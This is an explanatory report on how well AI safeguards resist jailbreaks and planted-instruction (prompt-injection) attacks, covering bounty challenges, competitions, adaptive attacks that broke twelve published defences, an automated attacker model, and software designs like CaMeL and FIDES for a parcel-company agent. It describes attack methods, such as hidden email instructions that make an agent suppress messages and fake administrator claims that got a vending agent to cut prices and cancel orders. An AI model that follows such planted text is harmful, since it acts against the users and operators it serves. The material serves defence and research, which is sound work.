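From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a model protected by safeguards and get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of work. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions, but four participants did so in the last two days. Anthropic accepted one participant's method as a universal jailbreak and judged another's to be borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

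If the challenge had lasted only five days, no one would have broken the system. Still, participants found only one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a much better record than that of the same family of models without classifiers, where 86 per cent of machine-written attacks succeeded.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and retrained them once it understood an attack.

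### The successor system

One of the original classifiers checked the question and the other checked the answer, so both could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation.

This required 50 per cent more computing, so the researchers added a first check that uses little computing. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, this check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already calculates while writing its answer. It passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers.

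Paid testers attacked each version. A flaw counts as high-risk in the table if one attack drew out answers to more than five of eight questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
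| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, testers found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues call this their strongest result, but the numbers are small. At the original design's failure rate, testers would have found between three and four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

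The fall in wrongful refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in the earlier paper, but they measured only 0.073 per cent when they tested the original design themselves. The clearest improvement is that the new system needs less computing power, which makes companies more likely to leave it switched on.

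The zeros in the table also call for caution. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but according to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss flaws that more skilled or better-equipped attackers would find.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, it says the answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

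The same report contains some of the best evidence that safeguards are improving. The Institute's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed a new method and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break the later one. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

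This comparison covers only two systems and one team of attackers. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the Institute, calls hours of effort "a pretty rough metric". The time needed also depends on the subject of the request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies described a model that resisted biological requests for about five hours but was jailbroken in about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Across developers, the time needed to jailbreak recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

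Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment in classifiers and special training. The Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition targeting AI agents. It found that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so a company cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to manipulate.

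In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four leading models. It measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

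The researchers collected 67 known techniques and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests covered five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks. If a combination did well on a few requests, the researchers tried it on larger sets. They counted it as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in a subject.

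| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The most expensive therefore cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest. For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was lower, at $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A newer version was not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in every other subject.

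Cost is a more useful measure than a success rate because an operator can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. But these figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude the cost of building it, so they are not market prices.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, and it depends on how long the researchers searched as well as on how strong the models are. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. More failed attempts would have raised the bound without any change to the models.

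Timm and colleagues also left adaptive attacks out of the leaderboard because of their cost, though they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their automatic judge missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. At that rate, a method that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and not count as universal. The researchers accept that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but do not think this affects the ranking.

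Timm and colleagues say that developers could close the gaps with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. They recommend combining several, including monitors for the model's reasoning and internal calculations, and filters that check the whole conversation. Both unbroken models came from companies that had been improving such defences for more than a year.

### Results from late 2026

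Gray Swan runs public competitions to break AI models. In the latest, held from November 16 to 27, 2026, participants succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent, according to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each message counted as an attempt. Success rates against individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never succeeded.

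Gray Swan also runs its own attacks on new models. In tests it reported in November, an attempt to break chemical-weapons safeguards had a 1.4 per cent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures or the Institute's hours, because a break in Gray Swan's competition is a single success, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. The rates do show that large differences between models persisted into late 2026, and that even the strongest model in the competition sometimes failed.

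### From weapons to customer records

None of the tests by Anthropic, FAR.AI or the Institute measured how well an agent keeps a company's secrets. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, sent the models requests as ordinary chat messages and gave them no tools. Any conclusion about the parcel company's agent is therefore an inference, but there are several reasons to expect weaker protection than in the tests.

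A developer can block instructions for making a nerve agent for all its customers, because nobody should get them. It can't do the same for a home address, because the model may need to give the address to the person who lives there but withhold it from everyone else. A weapons classifier wouldn't catch the address, and often the only protection is a line in the system prompt. Davies' comparison of five hours with 10 minutes suggests that a model can be much easier to break outside the subjects its developer has specially defended. However, that comparison still involved requests the developer wanted the model to refuse, so it does not directly measure how well a rule written by an operator holds up.

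Public benchmarks mostly do not yet measure how well safeguards against jailbreaking hold up. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1, 2026, with support from Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits data privacy because the right answer depends heavily on context, and it leaves malicious tool calls and the extraction of safety policies for later versions.

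An attacker may also need much less from a company's agent than a weapon-maker needs from a chatbot. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many correct answers, and a novice cannot easily tell which answers are wrong. Someone who wants a refund needs to succeed only once, and knows the attack has worked when the money arrives. This is closer to the public challenge, which graded attempts instantly, than to the weapons threat the challenge was meant to represent. A system can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still fail often enough to lose customer records.

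Account monitoring also works less well. Every message in the parcel company's chat window reaches the model's developer through the company's account, so the developer may notice that someone is attacking the agent, but only the company can tell which visitor it is. If the chat requires no login, a blocked visitor can return.

However, Quarkslab's long struggle with its client's assistant suggests that a written rule can be hard to get around. Developers also train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, which should help models follow any rule in a system prompt. And a company can enforce many of its rules in ordinary software, whereas no simple check can determine whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

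### What "no reliable defence" means

No defence is reliable, in the sense that nobody can promise it will stop a sufficiently determined attacker, but some defences can still be stronger than others. The theoretical limits on filters also establish only that no such promise can be made. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and says developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

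Safeguards still deter many attackers by making attacks take more work. Few people would spend seven hours of expert work to redirect one parcel, but some might do it for a database of home addresses. The Instagram thefts show how quickly an attack can become worthwhile once it takes only a conversation.

A jailbreak costs less to reuse than to find, because once someone publishes the method, others can copy it for almost nothing. If a $14,000 jailbreak worked on a thousand companies' agents built on the same model, it would cost $14 per company, although attackers might have to adjust it for differences in the agents' instructions and tools. The model's developer can shorten the time during which the jailbreak works by fixing the flaw. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), developers can usually do this once they know about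 a jailbreak, but researchers lack a safe and dependable way to tell them.

The parcel company has little influence over how hard a jailbreak is to find, but it can limit what an attacker gains from one by choosing which records and payments the agent's tools can reach.

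## How often do planted instructions still work on current models?

A planted instruction nearly always fails on the first try against the best-defended models of 2026, but an attacker who can keep trying succeeds much more often. In tests that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, an automated attacker eventually succeeded against the most resistant model in about a third of scenarios. Other published success rates range from zero to almost 80 per cent, depending largely on who attacked, how many tries they had and what counted as success.

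All these tests put an agent in the position of the parcel company's complaints agent and check whether it follows a stranger's planted text.

### Defences inside the model's channel

One group of defences changes the text that the model reads. With *spotlighting*, the company's software marks the complaint as untrusted, and the prompt includes instructions for handling marked text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the employee's request after the complaint to keep the model on that task. An operator can add either defence without changing the model.

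Developers can also train the model to rank its instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the *instruction hierarchy*, which assigns levels of privilege to the system prompt, the developer, the user and tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the more privileged one. The employee's request would then outrank any instruction in a complaint. *Adversarial training* adds examples of attacks and rewards the model for ignoring them.

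A *detector* is a classifier that checks each tool result before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Two less common detectors rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspicious text and instructs it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the text it read probably caused the call.

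All these methods depend on a model judging text correctly, and none of them changes what the agent is allowed to do. (Defences that restrict the agent's actions are the subject of the next section.)

### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Researchers most often test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. It launched with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. When the agent has finished, ordinary code rather than a model checks the simulated mailbox for the email. An agent that only writes about sending it does not count as compromised.

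AgentDojo also records whether the agent completed the user's task. A defence that blocked every calendar entry would stop the attack but score badly for usefulness.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers of defences tested them with the fixed, handwritten attacks supplied with benchmarks. This weakens the tests, because a detector can score perfectly by recognising superficial features of those particular texts.

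### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adjusted to each one. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
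|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

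Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are mainly defences against jailbreaks, failed in the same way.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. A defence that withstands automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

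These results show that someone can break each defence, but not how hard that would be. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. Their attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking the parcel company would not normally see. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They warn against ranking the defences, because they tested many of them on different tasks.

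### What a weaker attacker can do

AutoDojo gives the attacker much less to work with. The attacker does not know which defence the agent uses, sees only whether its attacks succeed, and has six rounds to improve them. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test ten defences.

On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded. Against Protect AI's detector, 7.2 per cent of fixed attacks and 15.4 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded. Against DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from what the agent reads, the figures were 12.6 and 33.4 per cent.

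The model behind the detector also made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded only 4.6 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 0.3 per cent of the fixed attacks with no defence, so almost any detector tested in front of it would have looked excellent.

PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless material that the agent needed.

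Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. When the user specified the action and all its details, attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3 per cent of the time. When the user left the action to a document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list, the rate was 54.2 per cent. For the parcel company, "change the address on order 4417 to this one" is therefore a safer request than "deal with this week's complaints", although the second saves an employee more time.

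### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition in planting instructions, with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

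Every model failed sometimes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5 per cent of attempts, and Kimi K2 had 4.8 per cent. The three Claude models had the lowest rates, at 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5.

These rates are lower because an attack must also be hidden to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply met the remaining conditions in only about half of those cases. The parcel company would want to count every harmful action, since a customer's address is exposed whether or not the agent mentions sending it.

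The results also look worse when counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1 per cent), although only one attempt in 200 worked. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked for the developers' separate filters to be off. Real attackers usually know less and face more protection, but one more skilled than the participants could exceed these rates.

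The researchers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked especially well on the other models, succeeding 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each. Someone who finds a way past the strongest model may therefore be able to attack many weaker ones successfully with little extra work.

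### Below 1 per cent, on old attacks

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held the competition repeatedly up to August 2026. Kurakin and colleagues report that by that autumn, attacks transferred from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

This is real progress, since in the original replay 45 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But replayed attacks are a static benchmark, because people wrote them for earlier models. Gray Swan also gave developers the attacks on their own models, so developers may have used the same material to train newer ones. A rate below 1 per cent shows that these attacks have largely stopped working, but it is weak evidence of how well a model will resist new attacks written for it.

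### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can keep generating new attacks during training so that a model doesn't learn only from old ones. Nasr and colleagues note that this was the only kind of adversarial training that gave image-recognition models meaningful robustness. OpenAI had already used an automated attacker to harden its browser agent, and GPT-Red applies the idea on a much larger scale.

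GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the model under attack earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both learn at the same time, so as each improves, the other's task gets harder. The rules allow GPT-Red to plant attacks only in places a real outsider might control, such as one search result or the body of an email. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.

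In early experiments with a single opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods, so OpenAI used many opponents with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing as the equivalent stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

They then ran GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more of them than the human participants had. They add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

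GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and dealt with customers through Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The agent had accepted a false claim that a message came from an administrator.

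OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked that model in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded. None of the original human attacks worked, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker that tested it, which probably improved its results. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping some strong attacks and whole types of task out of its training. In tests on these, the model resisted between just over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of attacks. Grading errors make a perfect score impossible, but the lower results are still much less reassuring than the 4 per cent. The tests left out OpenAI's protections outside the model, so a customer's agent might do better.

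### Google DeepMind's test with harmless goals

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether low scores on the Gray Swan attacks meant developers had solved the problem. They built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, a student books a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text to make the agent enter blood pressure readings in a health log.

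Using harmless goals tests whether a model ignores planted instructions separately from whether it recognises harmful requests, while other tests mix the two abilities together. A model may refuse to send passwords to a stranger because it recognises theft, but still follow a less suspicious instruction from the same source. With a harmless goal, the model can resist only by keeping to what the user asked.

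The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other protections around the Gemini models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted. The attacker could query the target up to 320 times per scenario and adjust its attempts between queries.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

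| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They do well on ordinary capability tests but resisted in only 1 per cent of scenarios at the full budget. A company that runs one of them to save money or keep its data in-house should expect planted instructions to work unless something outside the model stops them.

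Attack success depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario within 150 queries, so a developer who tested it only against those would have reported an attack success rate of zero. When the attacker was a copy of Gemini 4 Argon, the rate was 13 per cent after 150 queries and 34 per cent at the full budget.

Criminals may not all be able to do the same, because the researchers ran the attacks using Gemini 4 Argon without the safety classifiers that might stop an outside customer from using it this way. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries. But open-weight models keep improving and may get past the same defences next year.

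The success rates are probably higher than they would be for obvious theft, because the goals are harmless. But the test is quite realistic for many companies, because an attacker may also want a routine action, such as changing a delivery address.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Google's external protections turned on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries. That is far fewer than in the main test, but the protections may not fully explain the difference, because the smaller test also used malicious goals and gave the attacker fewer tries.

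### What repeated attempts add up to

In Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7 per cent, that gives about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is fairly close to the measured figure, but the one for a hundred is much too high.

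The likely reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose that this attacker can never succeed in 37 of every 100 scenarios, and that each attempt in the other 63 has a 7.5 per cent chance of succeeding. The attacker would then succeed in 4.7 per cent of all scenarios with one attempt, about 34 per cent with ten, and 63 per cent with a hundred. These assumptions were chosen to fit the observed rates for one and a hundred attempts, but they also match the rate for ten almost exactly.

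The published figures are also consistent with other splits. The 37 scenarios might be very hard rather than impossible, in which case attacks would succeed in some of them after a thousand attempts. Attempts may also resemble one another, so a model that resists the first is likely to resist the next.

Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies each failure should improve. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 4 Argon broke its copy in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries. If its chance of success per query had stayed constant, it would have reached about 26 per cent by 320 queries. It reached 34 per cent, though with only 100 scenarios, part of the difference could be chance.

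An attacker using the parcel company's complaint form can send a hundred complaints but usually can't see how the agent reacted to them. The attack success rate for a single attempt therefore understates the company's risk, while a test in which the attacker learns from every reply may overstate it.

### Figures for newer models

Attacks succeed less often on Anthropic's later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 came out the following month. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

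No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. That is a small sample, so the true success rate of attacks could plausibly still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. The result also covers only the attackers that Anthropic used. Gemini 4 Argon had resisted every attack too, until it was tested against a stronger attacker.

A model that resists every attack in one setting can still be vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

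### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 alone range from 0.5 to 63.0 per cent. The browser figures in the table below come from Anthropic, whose automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Successful attempts, in most cases only if hidden from the user | 0.5% |
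| Gray Swan competition | Scenarios that anyone broke | 35.1% |
| Replay of the competition's attacks | Old attacks that worked again | 2.5% |
| Repeated attempts | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Attacks that succeeded against the model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Attacks that succeeded with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the tests. Comparisons between models are even less reliable if each figure comes from a different test. Attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 34 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon. The first figure allows 15 attempts and the second up to 320, with a different attacker and different goals, so the gap does not mean that Anthropic's model is 17 times as safe. Kurakin and colleagues did not test any Claude model, so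 their study cannot show how Opus 5 would have done.

A company can compare two models fairly only if the same attacker had the same number of tries at the same tasks, with the same protections on. Even then, the result may not carry over to the company's own agent, which has different tools and reads different documents. The parcel company would learn more from testing a copy of its complaints agent, with invented orders and as many attempts as its web form would allow a stranger.

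## What can a company do if the model itself cannot be trusted?

A company can let the model propose actions and have ordinary software decide which ones to carry out. The software applies fixed rules to facts that a stranger cannot change with text, such as who has logged in and who placed an order. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system itself should enforce payment limits. A second model can review unclear cases, but OpenAI warns against relying on it alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

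A 1972 study for the US Air Force described a *reference monitor*, a component that decides whether to allow each access to a system. Narisetty and colleagues explain that a reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A language model is unsuitable for this job because strangers can influence it with text and nobody can verify everything it might do.

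### Redesigning the parcel agent

In the simplest version of the parcel company's agent, the software uses the company's own database account and carries out any well-formed tool call. The company can make this agent much safer in four steps without changing the model.

**A company can take the customer's identity from the login.** Customers log in before the agent can use any tool, and the software adds the logged-in account's number to every tool call. The model can fill in an order number but cannot choose the customer, so someone gains nothing by convincing it that they are another customer.

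**Each tool can check who owns an order.** Before a tool reads or changes an order, it confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in account. If a customer asks for a range of order numbers, as Tenable's researchers did with reservations, the tool returns only that customer's own orders. The address tool can write only to the address field. As a second barrier, each session can use a short-lived database credential that gives access to only one customer's orders. The agent then acts with the customer's authority instead of the company's, so it is no longer a confused deputy.

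A company can build limits into the agent's refund tool. The agent gives the tool an order number but cannot set the amount. The tool checks that the tracking system lists the parcel as lost and that the company has not already refunded it, then pays back what the customer paid, up to $100. An employee decides on anything larger. A daily cap on total refunds limits the loss if the tracking data is wrong.

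**A company can restrict where data goes.** Confirmations go only to the email address already on the account, and a customer who wants to change that address must first prove their identity another way. Meta's account-recovery tool lacked a working check of this kind. The chat window loads no images from other websites, and the complaints agent used by staff can email only colleagues.

OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else must make a separate decision. For the original parcel agent, that meant reading and redirecting every order on file. After the redesign, it means reading and redirecting one customer's orders and refunding up to $100 for each lost parcel, within the daily limit.

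### What the redesign does not stop

An intruder who has taken over a customer's account passes the ownership check, and one who finds an unprotected administration page bypasses the tools. The agent can still make false promises. The checks also depend on correct code and records. If a programmer forgets the ownership check in one tool, that tool can again access every order.

An attacker can also use planted text to misuse an innocent customer's authority. For example, a dishonest sender could write a delivery note that gets the model to call the address tool while the recipient is logged in. The ownership check would pass because the order belongs to the recipient's account, and the parcel would go to an address the sender chose.

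The company could prevent this by showing the new address on an ordinary web page and waiting for the customer to press a button. But that works only for the actions the company thought to protect. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. Renewing it may be within the agent's limits on supplier and amount, but nobody asked the agent to renew a contract. Rules about what an account may do cannot catch this, because they don't check whether the action belongs to the task. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all try to add that check.

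### CaMeL: plan before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
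2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and does jobs such as summarising it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against the operator's policies.

If an employee asks the complaints agent to summarise the week's complaints and email the result to a manager, the program fetches the complaints, summarises them and sends the email. An instruction planted in a complaint may distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that issues a refund. A policy can also block the email if the recipient's address came from a complaint.

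According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Its developers also demonstrated two ways information could leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stopped with an error.

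Newer tests confirm that CaMeL stops most attacks but show a much larger loss of usefulness. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), only about 1 per cent of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed just 13.3 per cent of tasks when nobody was attacking. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, down from 17.5 per cent without a defence, and CaMeL completed 27.5 per cent of tasks. One filter in the same test let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and kept usefulness at 90 per cent. The results depend partly on the policies, which the testers in *Beyond Instruction Override* wrote themselves, and on how many tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. CaMeL's program can contain branches for situations the planner foresaw, but a task like "deal with this week's complaints" leaves too much unknown until the agent has read the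 complaints.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each of the three agents. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as data, but then included it in its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. As a result, an instruction planted in the database made the sending agent send the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels.

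### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

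Software checks the labels before a consequential tool call. It allows an action such as a payment only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. A tool that sends data can also run if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

These rules would block most useful work if the planning model read every email, so FIDES hides untrusted text behind a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have a separate model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also read the text and change its plan. Software then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted and restricts what it can do.

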